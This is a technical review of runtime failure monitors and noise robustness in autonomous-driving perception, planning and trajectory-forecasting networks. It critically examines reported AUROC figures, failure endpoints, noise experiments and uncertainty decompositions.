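Reducing an error map to one score loses the location of the error. On a map of 200 by 200 half-metre cells, 400 fully uncertain cells give an average uncertainty of 0.01 if the rest are certain. The average is the same whether they form a 10-by-10-metre block on the road ahead or are scattered along the edges of buildings. *Better than Average* (2026) compares ways of reducing uncertainty maps to one score for detecting failed segmentations and unfamiliar images. It finds important shortcomings in scores that treat pixels separately, and proposes one that also depends on how the uncertainty is arranged in space.

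Even the choice between summing and averaging uncertainty across pixels can affect the score. In medical scans, *ValUES* (2024) found that the summed uncertainty rose with the size of the segmented object, but the average did not. On a road, a sum could therefore give a nearby lorry a higher score than a distant pedestrian just because the lorry covers more pixels. *U-SEG* (2026) compared several uncertainty measures and ways of combining them across pixels, and found no measure that was best for every task.

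A single score can also hide the cause of the uncertainty. In their survey of monitors, Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment in which different uncertainty measures responded to different kinds of sensor degradation. The experimenters combined several measures instead of choosing one. A system that receives the measures separately could in principle distinguish a dirty lens from darkness, which may call for a different response.

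### How noise changes a flag

Suppose a monitor's scores for right outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores for wrong outputs follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds 1. Its AUROC is 0.92. Now suppose that noise adds 1 to every score, or subtracts 1 from every score:

| Situation | AUROC | Right outputs that trigger an alarm | Wrong outputs without an alarm |
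|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 0.92 | 16% | 16% |
| Noise adds 1 | 0.92 | 50% | 2% |
| Noise subtracts 1 | 0.92 | 2% | 50% |

The order of the scores stays the same, so AUROC doesn't change. But false alarms triple when noise raises the scores, and the monitor misses half of the errors when noise lowers them. A drop in the scores is more dangerous because the monitor raises fewer alarms just as the input gets worse.

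Anyone who has the scores and knows how far they have shifted can correct for the shift by moving the threshold to 2 or 0, but a module that receives only flags cannot. If 5% of outputs are wrong, the upward shift raises the share of outputs that trigger an alarm from 19% to 52%. The same increase would occur without a shift if the share of wrong outputs rose to 53%. An adaptive threshold, such as one that flags the highest 10% of recent scores, would withstand a uniform shift, but it would not reveal a real increase in errors because it always flags the same share of outputs.

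A flag discards information on clean input too. When 5% of outputs are wrong, a score of 1.1 means a 6% probability of error and a score of 4 means 96%, but both produce the same flag. A planner might reasonably slow down a little at 6% and brake at 96%.

### Monitors that read a detector's activations

Many monitors for object detectors use *activations*, the values that a network's internal layers compute. In *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020) computed the mean, maximum and standard deviation of each channel in the last layer of such a network. They then trained a classifier on these numbers to predict whether the detector's mean average precision (mAP) on an image would fall below a threshold. The mAP is the average across object classes of a score that reflects both missed objects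 and false detections.

They tested the monitor on KITTI, recorded in Germany, and on BDD, the American dataset that includes rain and night. In some tests, they trained both the detector and the monitor on one dataset and then moved them together to the other. The results for the larger of their two detectors were:

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC, activations | AUROC, average detection confidence | Share of failures flagged |
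|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | KITTI | 0.846 | 0.358 | 66.0% |
| KITTI | BDD | 0.825 | 0.710 | 78.7% |
| BDD | BDD | 0.795 | 0.665 | 52.4% |
| BDD | KITTI | 0.587 | 0.566 | 81.4% |

The activations predicted the detector's failures better than its own confidence did in every test. The monitor kept most of its ranking ability when it was trained on KITTI and tested on BDD, but its AUROC dropped almost to chance when it was trained on BDD and tested on KITTI, even though BDD is the more varied dataset.

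Rahman and colleagues conclude from the last column that the monitor becomes more useful on an unfamiliar dataset, where the detector makes more mistakes. But a monitor can also catch more failures by flagging more frames, and they do not report the matching false-alarm rates. If the scores followed normal distributions of equal width, as in the example above, the figures for the monitor trained on BDD would imply that it flagged about 13% of the good frames on BDD and 72% on KITTI. This is a rough estimate, but a monitor with an AUROC of 0.587 is unlikely to catch 81% of failures without many false alarms. AUPR rose from 0.595 on BDD to 0.822 on KITTI, probably because failures were more common on KITTI.

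*Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (2020) reports much better results for a later monitor, which predicts the mAP over a window of successive frames. On driving datasets not used in its training, it caught 95% of the failures with false-alarm rates of 5% to 11%, compared with 48% to 95% for two baselines. Averaging over several frames probably makes the task easier, because a single difficult object has less effect. Training on two datasets instead of one may also have prepared the monitor for changes in the data. Poor transfer is therefore not inevitable, although a warning about several frames shows less precisely when the error occurred.

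The definition of a failure can hide errors. Suppose an image contains one pedestrian and five vehicles, and the detector finds the pedestrian but only three of the vehicles. With no false detections, its average precision is 1 for pedestrians and about 0.6 for vehicles, so the mean average precision (mAP) is about 0.8. If failure means an mAP below 0.5, the image counts as correct no matter where the two missed vehicles are. Even missing all five vehicles would not count as a failure, since the mAP would be exactly 0.5.

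For this reason, *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2024) labels a lidar frame as an error if the detector misses at least one object. It also found that activations from earlier layers helped detect errors but required more computation. Lidar scans are sparse, and the last layer may no longer contain enough detail about a small object. However, the new label does not distinguish between a missed car far away and a missed pedestrian in front of the vehicle.

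A newer monitor, described in *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026), uses a narrower label that counts only missed road users up to 50 m ahead and 5.5 m to either side. A detected object also counts as missed if its estimated position is more than 3 m off. The monitor summarises the activations of four successive frames and reaches an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a single frame. The detector's highest confidence score does worse than chance, at 0.436, probably because frames with missed objects tend to contain more objects and so are more likely to include one that is easy to detect.

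The TRIM monitor has to flag 76% of the good frames to also catch 95% of the error frames. The test set has 918 error frames and 5,101 good ones, so the monitor would flag about 4,700 frames, of which 18% would contain an error, compared with 15% of frames picked at random. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore recommend using the monitor alongside other evidence, not as an alarm by itself.

Their repeated training runs also show that a fixed threshold can give unstable results even on clean input. Over three runs with different random starts, AUROC had a standard deviation of only 0.003, but the share of error frames flagged at a threshold of 0.5 averaged 66% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The scores must have shifted between runs while their ranking quality stayed nearly the same, as in the worked example.

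A similar discrepancy appears for cameras. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) describes a monitor that combines activations from several layers, weighted by attention. On KITTI, with the DETR detector, it had an AUROC of 0.912, compared with 0.891 for a monitor that used only the last layer. At the chosen thresholds, however, it missed 21% of the error frames, while the simpler monitor missed 6%. A developer who chose by AUROC alone would therefore get the monitor that misses more errors on KITTI, at least until the threshold was adjusted. On the larger BDD100K dataset, LFA was better on both measures.

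### Predicting collisions from a planner's features

Monitors can also predict failures of the plan. *CATPlan* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this for UniAD and VAD, two networks that plan a path from camera images. Both are trained with a collision loss, which penalises a path that comes too close to another road user. CATPlan adds a small network that learns to predict this loss from the planner's internal features for the planned path and the movements of other road users.

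The training target is a yes/no label for whether the loss is above zero. Xiong and colleagues reasonably discard the size of the loss because it does not reflect speed, so it is a misleading measure of collision severity. The resulting probability applies to the whole path, so it doesn't indicate when the car might collide or with whom.

On ordinary driving data from nuScenes, CATPlan reached an AUROC of 0.803 for UniAD and 0.922 for VAD. At the alarm threshold that caught half of the collisions, 31% of its alarms were correct for UniAD and 46% for VAD, although only about 8% and 6% of the test samples, respectively, were collisions. In simulated emergencies, its AUROC was 0.706.

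The baseline in these tests compared the planned path with a distribution over the future positions of each road user. It reached an AUROC of only 0.563 for UniAD and 0.612 for VAD, and was no better than chance in the simulation. Xiong and colleagues set the spread of the distribution to the size of the car and increased it steadily with time, instead of learning it. They also note that the probabilities of the different forecasts may be uncalibrated. The comparison therefore shows that this particular distribution was weak, but doesn't establish that a single learned score is better than more detailed reports in general.

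CATPlan performed worse on unfamiliar driving sequences. Its average precision was 66% on data held out from the training set but 37% on the test set. In the simulator, its results were nearly perfect when training and test data came from the same sequences. Xiong and colleagues attribute the drop on the test set to differences between sequences. Another possible cause is that the planners had also been trained on the nuScenes training data, so CATPlan mostly learned from their behaviour in familiar scenes.

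In one simulated scene, UniAD failed to detect a bus directly ahead. CATPlan gave no warning, because it receives internal features only for objects the planner detected. If noise kept the planner from detecting a road user, CATPlan would miss it too. The simulator does not model bad weather, so the tests don't measure how often this would happen in fog or rain.

### Does a monitor need internal features?

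Xiong and colleagues compared CATPlan with the rule-based baseline and with a simpler network that also reads internal features. They did not test a trained monitor that uses only the planner's outputs. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, made this comparison for VAD and for LaneSegNet, a network that draws a map of the surrounding lanes from seven cameras. They asked three questions:

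1. **Do errors increase when the internal features are unusual?** They fitted a mixture of normal distributions to the features from training and used the negative log-likelihood of new features as a novelty score.
2. **Can a classifier learn to predict failures from the internal features?** They trained small networks to do this without changing LaneSegNet or VAD.
3. **Do the internal features add anything to a good monitor that lacks them?** They trained one monitor without internal features and another with them added, and tested both on the same frames.

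Each test needs an *endpoint*, a definition of the failure that the monitor has to predict. For LaneSegNet, Advani and colleagues match predicted lanes with real ones and count a frame as a failure if the matched lanes are more than 0.5 m apart on average. For VAD, the main endpoint is an average distance of more than 2 m between the planned path and the human driver's path over the next three seconds.

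The monitor without internal features uses 167 numbers that summarise LaneSegNet's predicted lanes, such as their confidence, length and curvature. For VAD, it uses 24 numbers, which give the planned path, the car's own motion and the driving command (for example, to turn left). The AUROC values were:

| Information used by the trained monitor | LaneSegNet | VAD |
|---|---|---|
| Internal features | 0.780 | 0.868 |
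| Outputs (for VAD, also the car's motion and command) | 0.825 | 0.924 |
| Both | 0.811 | 0.917 |

A monitor with a different design took the shapes of up to 64 predicted lanes as input, along with the 167-number summary, and scored 0.809. Adding the lane shapes did not help here, perhaps because the summary already contained the properties that matter.

The novelty score predicted LaneSegNet's failures moderately well, with an AUROC of up to 0.729. For VAD, on an endpoint that also included collisions, the score did little or no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.500 for camera features and 0.526 for features of the top-down map. A classifier trained on VAD's planning features reached 0.844 on the same endpoint.

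Advani and colleagues used a *bootstrap* to test whether the internal features added anything. They drew 2,000 random samples from the validation data, with replacement, and recalculated the difference in AUROC for each. Because neighbouring frames look alike, they drew groups of related frames rather than single frames. The middle 95% of the resulting differences gives a confidence interval. For LaneSegNet, adding the internal features changed AUROC by −0.014, with an interval from −0.035 to 0.008. Over five training runs, the change was +0.006, with an interval from −0.016 to 0.027. Both intervals include zero, so there is no clear evidence of a gain, although a small one is not ruled out.

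Combining the scores of the two LaneSegNet monitors, rather than their inputs, also made little practical difference. If a system rejected the 20% of frames with the highest risk, the failure rate among the remaining frames would be 32.86% with the output monitor and 32.78% with the combined one.

The choice of baseline strongly affects such comparisons. On VAD's endpoint with collisions, a monitor given the car's motion and command had an AUROC of 0.753, and one given the planned path and command had 0.815. The monitor using internal features beat both, at 0.844, but the one given motion, path and command together reached 0.900. A study that used only one of the weaker baselines would have concluded that internal access was valuable.

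### The objection that the test is circular

The monitor without internal features may have an unfair advantage on VAD's main endpoint, which measures the error of the planned path, because it receives that path as an input. Some kinds of path, such as a fast one through a turn, are more likely to differ from the human driver's, and a classifier can learn this without detecting anything wrong with the planner's perception of the road.

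Advani and colleagues respond with two endpoints that depend on information the monitor lacks. One counts planned paths that pass within 1 m of another road user, and the other counts those that touch the edge of the road when the human driver's path does not. For road users, the internal features and the monitor without them scored almost the same (AUROC 0.705 and 0.703). For the road edge, the internal features scored 0.780, the monitor without them 0.818, and the two combined 0.802.

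This answers part of the objection, because the 24 numbers included neither the positions of other road users nor the edge of the road. But both endpoints still depend on the planned path, and some paths are riskier than others on almost any road. The published results for passing too close to road users don't include a monitor that combines both sources, so they don't answer the third question for that endpoint. That endpoint is arguably the most important for safety, and neither monitor predicted it well.

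On other endpoints, monitors achieved high AUROC values partly by recognising turns. When failure meant that the planned path's final direction differed from the human driver's by more than 10°, the driving command alone reached an AUROC of 0.795, because such differences are rare on straight roads. On strongly curved paths, where they were most common, every monitor was close to chance. A monitor can therefore score well across all driving but perform poorly in the situations that produce most of these failures.

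LaneSegNet calculates its lanes from its internal features, so those features must contain at least as much information about the camera images as the outputs do, and the audit does not show otherwise. But Advani and colleagues had to compress the features. They averaged them over four large regions of the top-down map and then reduced the result to 128 numbers, which could remove the signs of an error in a single lane. For LaneSegNet, the audit therefore compares two simplified reports, and a monitor that keeps more spatial detail might still benefit from internal access.

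It also contains no test with corrupted input, and Advani and colleagues say that further work should cover changed conditions. Noise could favour either kind of monitor. Fog does not affect a car's measurement of its own speed, so a monitor that uses this measurement might remain fairly reliable. But the internal features might respond to fog before the planned path looks unusual. The LaneSegNet endpoint would need to change for a test with corrupted input, because it excludes frames in which no predicted lane matches a real one. If noise made the network miss every lane in a frame, that frame would be left out of the results instead of counting as a failure.

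### Full and simplified reports on damaged input

TRIM and LFA were also tested only on the ordinary images or scans in their datasets. None of the monitor studies above compares full and simplified reports in the same system on corrupted input, so they cannot show how much the missing detail matters when noise increases.

The closest comparison is the VG-SAF ablation, in which the single trust weight for each sensor seemed to reduce planning errors more than the detailed map did. This is plausible because one number per sensor is enough to decide which sensor to rely on more. Deciding on which side to pass a cyclist whose position is uncertain would require more information. A fair test of that decision would keep the detector and the noise the same, give one planner the full covariance and another only its area, and adjust each planner to the report it receives.

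## How position noise degrades trajectory forecasts

A small error in a tracked position can become much larger in the forecast. Suppose a car drives along a straight road, and a simple forecaster has its position now, $x_0$, and one second ago, $x_{-1}$. If the forecaster assumes constant speed, it places the car 6 s ahead at

$$\hat x_6=x_0+6(x_0-x_{-1})=7x_0-6x_{-1}.$$

An error in the current position counts seven times, and an error in the earlier one counts six times with the opposite sign. If both errors have standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$, the forecast's error has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{85-84\rho}$. For $\sigma=0.1$ m this gives:

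| Errors in the two positions | Error 6 s ahead |
|---|---|
| Identical | 0.10 m |
| Correlation 0.9 | 0.31 m |
| Correlation 0.5 | 0.66 m |
| Independent | 0.92 m |

Independent errors in two position measurements make the estimated speed wrong, and the forecast carries that error forward for six seconds. If the tracker places the car 0.1 m too far forward in both measurements, the errors cancel and the speed is still right.

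The forecast error also depends on how much of the history the forecaster uses. With two positions only 0.1 s apart, independent position errors of 0.1 m produce a forecast error of 8.6 m. With a straight line fitted to 50 positions over about five seconds, the forecast error falls to 0.08 m, provided the car keeps its speed, because most of the position errors cancel. If all 50 positions have the same 0.1 m error, the forecast is also off by 0.1 m. An error that grows steadily from zero to 0.5 m over the five seconds shifts the forecast by 1.1 m, because it looks like extra speed. How the errors change over time therefore matters as much as their size, and real tracker errors often persist from frame to frame.

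### Why forecasters rarely train on noisy tracks

Most large forecasting datasets contain cleaned tracks. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021), which introduced the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, explains that tracks from a car's onboard system can have large position errors and inconsistent motion. Waymo therefore labelled the data with a more accurate offline system, so that forecasting models could learn how road users behave instead of how to correct for tracking errors.

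Xu, Chambon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Motion Forecasting with Real-World Perception Inputs* that the usual approach assumes perfect maps, detection and tracking. A forecaster developed this way may depend on precision it will not get on the road. The problem had already appeared in *Implicit Latent Variable Model for Scene-Consistent Motion Forecasting* (2020), which tested forecasters on the output of a real perception system. Several of the older models gave competitive results only after training on tracks with added random noise.

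Real perception output also makes forecasts harder to score. As *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) explains, the evaluator must first match each detected object to a labelled one, so a missed or mismatched detection changes the forecast's score. Adding artificial noise to clean tracks avoids this problem because each track's object is already known.

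### Five forecasters on noisy Argoverse 2 tracks

*Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise* (Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to test five recent forecasters: DeMo, DeMo++, QCNet, SIMPL and Forecast-MAE. All five are Transformers trained on clean tracks from Argoverse 2, a dataset of about 250,000 scenes from six US cities. They receive a map and five seconds of each road user's position, speed and heading, sampled ten times a second. They predict six possible paths over the next six seconds, each with a confidence score.

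The noise depends on how the car learns about an object:

- **Objects that the car's own sensors detect** get *sensing noise*, drawn from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is 0.001 times the distance. At 100 m this is 0.1 m for position, 0.1 m/s for speed and 0.1 radians (5.7°) for heading.
- **Objects out of the sensors' view** have positions that other vehicles or roadside equipment send by radio, known as vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication. A sender that misjudges its own position passes on the error. Salehi and colleagues give this *V2X noise* a standard deviation of up to 2 m, and later up to 5 m.

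The car always detects an unobstructed object within 90 m. Beyond that, the probability of detection falls steadily to zero at 140 m. The radio link has no delays or lost messages.

DeMo++, the most recent of the five, had these average errors over the predicted path:

| Noise | Best of six paths (minADE) | Path with highest confidence | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 m | 1.50 m | 0.89 m | 2.5 |
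| Sensing noise only | 0.86 m | 1.77 m | 0.91 m | 2.1 |
| Sensing noise and 0.5 m of V2X noise | 1.33 m | 2.64 m | 1.31 m | 2.0 |
| Sensing noise and 1 m of V2X noise | 1.82 m | 3.54 m | 1.72 m | 1.9 |
| Sensing noise and 2 m of V2X noise | 2.46 m | 4.79 m | 2.33 m | 1.9 |

Sensing noise alone raised DeMo++'s minADE by 41%. It also raised the miss rate, the share of road users for whom none of the six predicted paths ended within 2 m of the true endpoint, from 12% to 16%. Salehi and colleagues describe the forecasters as relatively robust to sensing noise, which is too generous for DeMo++. The effect looks small only next to V2X noise, which at 2 m brought minADE to four times its clean value.

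Heading errors may explain part of why sensing noise makes forecasts worse. A car travelling at 36 km/h covers 60 m in six seconds, and a heading error of 5.7° moves the end of that path 6 m sideways. A forecasting model can use earlier positions to partly correct the heading, but clean tracks provide little training signal for learning this correction.

A wrong starting point is a simpler explanation for part of the V2X result. If the 2 m applies to each coordinate separately, the last known position of an object reported by radio is on average 2.5 m from the true one. A forecast that started there would be 2.5 m off along its whole length even if it got the motion right. This could also explain why minADE rose fourfold and minFDE only threefold, from 1.12 m to 3.40 m. A wrong starting point adds a similar distance everywhere, which is a larger proportion of the small average error than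 of the final one. Salehi and colleagues conclude instead that noise distorts the shape of the path more than its endpoint, but the endpoint error grew more in metres.

DeMo++ performed worst on road users that the car's own sensors had hardly seen. Even when the sensors had covered more than 90% of a road user's history, minADE was 52% higher with 2 m of V2X noise than on clean data. Salehi and colleagues attribute this increase to the few positions that came from V2X. But sensing noise alone raised minADE by 41% across the whole dataset, so it may well account for most of the 52%.

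The other four forecasters also became much less accurate, with errors of up to six times the clean value. Forecast-MAE had the largest errors, and SIMPL's minFDE reached about 5 m, while QCNet and DeMo++ stayed below 4 m. Salehi and colleagues observe that forecasters ranked lower on the Argoverse 2 leaderboard were more sensitive to noise. The order is not exact, since Forecast-MAE had larger errors than SIMPL but ranks higher (80th versus 134th). Five models are also too few to show that leaderboard rank reliably predicts robustness.

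### The ranking of the candidate paths

A planner relies on confidence scores because the best of the six paths cannot be identified in advance. Salehi and colleagues report that strong noise also impairs the ranking of the paths. Their direct evidence is one example scene, in which the path with the highest confidence was no longer the most accurate. *Mind the Noise* (Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues, 2026), which reports an earlier test, describes the top-ranked path as often the least accurate under strong noise, but it also refers to a single scene.

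The averages over the whole dataset are less clear. For DeMo++, the difference in error between the top-ranked path and the best one grows from 0.89 m to 2.33 m, which matters to a planner that follows the top-ranked path. But the ratio of the two errors falls from 2.5 to 1.9. If noise makes all six paths worse and spreads them further apart, the difference can grow even if the model ranks them as well as before. The ratio can also fall without any improvement in ranking, because a starting error common to all six paths moves the ratio closer to 1.

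A better test would count how often the top-ranked path is also the most accurate. Picking a path at random would succeed one time in six, so a drop towards 17% would show that the ranking had failed. Salehi and colleagues do not report this count, and they did not measure the calibration of the confidence scores.

### Retraining or filtering

Salehi and colleagues tried two remedies on DeMo++ and Forecast-MAE, the least and the most noise-sensitive of the five models. The first was to retrain them on tracks containing sensing noise and V2X noise with a standard deviation chosen at random between 0.1 m and 2 m. The models' design and training settings stayed the same.

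The alternative was to clean the tracks with a Kalman filter and keep the original forecasters. The filter predicts each new position from the previous ones, then takes a weighted average of this prediction and the new measurement. The weights depend on how much error the designer expects in each. This filter assumed constant speed between measurements.

The results, relative to the clean errors of the original forecasters, were approximately as follows:

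| Forecaster and remedy | Increase in error, 2 m of V2X noise | Increase in error, 5 m of V2X noise | minFDE, 5 m of V2X noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeMo++, filtered tracks | 2.5× | 3× | 3.0 m |
| DeMo++, retrained | below 1.2× | below 1.5× | 1.5 m |
| Forecast-MAE, filtered tracks | 4× | 8× | 9.8 m |
| Forecast-MAE, retrained | below 1.2× | below 1.5× | 1.8 m |

Retraining on noisy data was clearly the better remedy, and it still worked at noise levels well above those in the training data. It also nearly eliminated the difference between the two forecasters. Much of Forecast-MAE's sensitivity to noise therefore came from its clean training data rather than its design.

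However, Salehi and colleagues chose the filter's settings by trial, and these settings assume a position error of 0.3 m, even when the real error was 2 m or 5 m. A rough calculation that treats the speed as known shows that the filter would give about equal weight to its own prediction and the new measurement, which would reduce independent errors of 2 m only to about 1.2 m. If it were set for 2 m errors, it would give each measurement about a tenth of the weight and reduce the errors to about 0.5 m. The filter also cleaned only the track of the road user whose path the model was predicting, not those of the surrounding traffic. The experiment shows that retraining beats this particular filter, but a filter that adapted to the sender's accuracy might do considerably better.

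The artificial noise also favours retraining in two ways. First, the V2X errors appear to be independent from one time step to the next, so a forecaster can learn to average them out over 50 positions, as the straight-line fit does. Satellite positioning errors usually change much more slowly than ten times a second, and an offset that lasts for the whole history would not average out. A sideways offset of 2 m could even put a car in the wrong lane on the map. Second, V2X noise affects only the positions. If the speed and heading of radioed objects stay exact, a retrained forecaster could learn to rely on them, but the values from a real sender would be slightly wrong too.

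Hagenus and colleagues warn that training on disturbed data often reduces accuracy on clean data. Salehi and colleagues did not test the retrained forecasters on completely clean tracks, because every test included at least sensing noise. But with sensing noise alone, the increase in error stayed below 1.2-fold, so the loss of accuracy on clean data is probably small for these models.

### When training on noise is not enough

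Because retraining worked so well, Salehi and colleagues question whether forecasters need separate modules to remove noise. Evidence from pedestrian forecasting suggests they sometimes do. In *NATRA*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) added independent noise of 0.4 m to the tracks of pedestrians and other road users in both the training and test data. Four forecasters still made clearly larger errors than with clean tracks.

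The shorter history may be one reason. Pedestrian datasets of this kind usually provide eight past positions, 0.4 s apart, and ask for a forecast 4.8 s ahead. If a straight line is fitted to those eight positions, independent errors of 0.4 m in the positions lead to an error of about 1 m at the end of the forecast. With the 50 positions of Argoverse 2, the error would be about 0.3 m even at 6 s. A pedestrian also moves only about half a metre between consecutive positions, so noise of 0.4 m is nearly as large as the movement.

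Li and colleagues place a denoising network in front of the forecaster and train it with three aims:

- The cleaned track should contain as much information as possible about the true future path and as little as possible about the noisy input. This pushes the network to discard whatever doesn't help to predict the future.
- The network should be able to fill in positions that the researchers have hidden, so that the cleaned track still has the structure of a real one.
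- Forecasts from the cleaned track should be more accurate than forecasts from the noisy one.

Li and colleagues' method needs the true future path only during training. They report that it beats forecasters that were also trained on noisy tracks, so denoising can improve forecasts beyond what noisy training achieves. Their result is compatible with Salehi and colleagues' finding because they used different forecasters and much shorter histories.

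Another option is to give the forecaster information about the noise instead of removing it. *EgoTraj-Bench* (2025), which uses a robot's camera view of surrounding pedestrians, provides a flag marking each past position as valid or invalid. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (da Silva Martins, 2026) provides the tracker's uncertainty estimate, so that the forecaster can rely less on doubtful positions.

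### Tracks that switch to another vehicle

Besides making position errors, a tracker can confuse two vehicles and assign part of one's history to the other. *Motion Prediction Performance Analysis for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Trabelsi, Beveridge and Blanchard, 2021) studied how these identity switches affect three forecasters on the Lyft dataset. All three received top-down images of the past second and predicted the next five seconds. The first used no tracking and received only the vehicles' positions at each moment. The second also received arrows linking each vehicle's past positions to its current one. The third, a hybrid model, added a separate network that processed each vehicle's track.

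With perfect tracks, tracking information reduced the average error slightly, from 1.38 m to 1.33 m with the arrows and 1.35 m for the hybrid. The benefit disappeared once about 0.8% of tracks contained an identity switch. With the output of a real tracker, which had won a competition on nuScenes, the two models that used tracking did worse than the model without it, with average errors of 1.48 m and 1.49 m.

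Tracking helped most in crowded scenes, but trackers also make the most mistakes there. When another road user was within 4 m, the error of the model without tracking was 12.6% higher than for moving vehicles in general. The increase was about 9% for the other two models with perfect tracks. With the real tracker, the model with arrows did worse in crowded scenes than the model without tracking, with an error of 2.18 m compared with 2.06 m.

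The threshold of 0.8% is probably too pessimistic for real switches. At a rate of 1%, a single wrong position per affected track raised the hybrid's average error over all vehicles by 0.14 m. If only 1% of vehicles were affected, the error for each must have risen by about 14 m, or 7 m if every switch damaged two tracks. Errors this large suggest that many of the artificial switches involved vehicles far apart, while real trackers mostly confuse neighbours. The test with the real tracker, where the hybrid's average error also rose by 0.14 m, is better evidence, but Trabelsi and colleagues do not report how many of the tracks contained a switch.

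### Missing maps, late detections and wrong headings

Muñoz Sánchez, Silvas and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Benchmark of Road User Trajectory Prediction Models for Automated Driving*, chose their disturbances from faults they had seen when running forecasters in a real vehicle. They removed the map, deleted all past positions except the latest to imitate a late detection, or rotated the last observed heading by 90°. They then retrained each forecaster on a mixture of clean and disturbed data, separately for each fault. The minADE over eight seconds on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset was:

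| Forecaster | Clean | No map | Late detection | Heading wrong by 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 8.83 m | 8.83 m | 8.83 m | 8.83 m |
| LSTM | 5.16 m | 5.16 m | 9.44 m | 23.45 m |
| LSTM, retrained | 5.17–5.39 m | – | 9.37 m | 6.30 m |
| MotionCNN | 1.39 m | 2.93 m | 3.96 m | 18.74 m |
| MotionCNN, retrained | 1.34–1.45 m | 1.59 m | 1.75 m | 1.46 m |
| MultiPath++ | 1.34 m | 2.30 m | 2.49 m | 20.70 m |
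| MultiPath++, retrained | 1.28–1.56 m | 1.81 m | 2.40 m | 1.31 m |

The LSTM, a network that reads a track step by step, takes no account of the map or other road users. MotionCNN and MultiPath++ use both, which explains their much lower errors on clean data. The constant-velocity forecaster extends the current motion without using the heading or past positions, so none of the faults affected it.

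The wrong heading had by far the largest effect because forecasters commonly rotate the whole scene to align it with the road user's heading. A heading that is wrong by 90° therefore rotates the map and all the surrounding traffic by 90°. All three learned forecasters then did worse than the constant-velocity one by a factor of two or more.

Retraining almost eliminated this error for MotionCNN and MultiPath++, but the test was fairly easy because the heading was always off by exactly 90°. A forecaster can recognise that from the past positions and rotate the scene back. Random heading errors would be harder to correct. Retraining also cannot restore the history that is missing after a late detection. It still helped MotionCNN a good deal with late detections, but the error of MultiPath++ fell only from 2.49 m to 2.40 m.

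Retraining with missing maps raised MultiPath++'s error on clean data by 16%. In most other cases the error changed by less than 5%, and sometimes it fell. Some individual forecasts became more accurate when Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues removed the map, even before retraining. They suggest that the forecasters had not learned the correct relationships between road users and the road.

Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues object to relying on this remedy alone, because engineers can add only the faults they have thought of, and a forecaster may fail again when it meets a different one. They did not test this objection in their experiments, where they evaluated each retrained forecaster only on the fault it had trained with. Salehi and colleagues later found that forecasters coped with noise at 5 m, which was stronger than the noise they had trained on. This only partly answers the objection, because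 the noise was of the same kind.

The straight-line fit shows why training on one kind of noise may not help a forecaster with another. Fitting a line to 50 positions removes most independent noise, so training on such noise should encourage a forecaster to do something similar. But if an identity switch moves only the last position by 20 m, the fitted line shifts by 4.4 m at six seconds. A forecaster that ignored isolated outliers would handle this switch well, but training on normally distributed noise would not encourage it to ignore them.

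## Whether a forecaster's own uncertainty registers a noisy history

Salehi and colleagues found that noisy tracks raised forecasting errors as much as sixfold. A planner could allow for some of this added error if the forecaster's stated uncertainty also rose. How far it should rise depends on the size of the noise. Suppose a pedestrian's free choice of path gives a standard deviation of 1 m, and noise in the history adds an independent error of 0.3 m. The correct total is $\sqrt{1^2+0.3^2}=1.04$ m, barely above 1 m. If the noise adds 2 m, the total should be 2.24 m, and a forecaster that still outputs 1 m is badly overconfident.

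### Splitting the uncertainty of a forecast

Suppose an ensemble of two networks forecasts the path of a car approaching a junction, where it may turn or go straight. In one case, both networks give each option a probability of 0.5. In another, one network gives turning a probability of 1, and the other gives going straight a probability of 1. In both cases the averaged forecast is 50/50, so its entropy is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2).

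This total is the sum of two parts. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual networks. The epistemic part is the remainder, which is the mutual information that Pavlitska and colleagues computed for pixels. When both networks output 50/50, each has an entropy of 0.69, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. When each is certain of a different answer, each has zero entropy, so the whole 0.69 is epistemic.

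Real forecasters output paths instead of probabilities for named options. Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2024), in *Stochasticity in Motion*, therefore fit a mixture of normal distributions to the final positions that each member predicts. They draw samples from every mixture and average the negative log density, once under the mixture each sample came from and once under all the mixtures combined. The difference is the epistemic part.

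Once the members' forecasts no longer overlap, this measure does not change with the distance between them. Two confident networks get an epistemic uncertainty of 0.69 whether their endpoints are 2 m or 20 m apart, and three networks cannot exceed 1.10, the natural logarithm of 3. Splitting the variance instead, as Loquercio and colleagues do, avoids this limit, and the epistemic part would be 1 m² for endpoints 2 m apart and 100 m² for endpoints 20 m apart. But Distelzweig and colleagues consider variance less suitable for forecasts with several separate paths.

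It is also unclear in advance whether noise should raise the aleatoric or the epistemic part of the uncertainty. *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction* (Marvi, Rist and colleagues, 2025) lists sensor noise as a source of aleatoric uncertainty, which is the usual classification. A network can learn to associate the two only if its training tracks were noisy. In the paper's single-pass forecaster, the aleatoric part of the position uncertainty is $\beta/(\alpha-1)$ and the epistemic part is $\beta/((\alpha-1)\nu)$, where the network outputs $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\nu$. The epistemic part is therefore the aleatoric part divided by $\nu$, and anything that raises $\beta$ raises both.

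### Pedestrian tracks with simulated sensor noise

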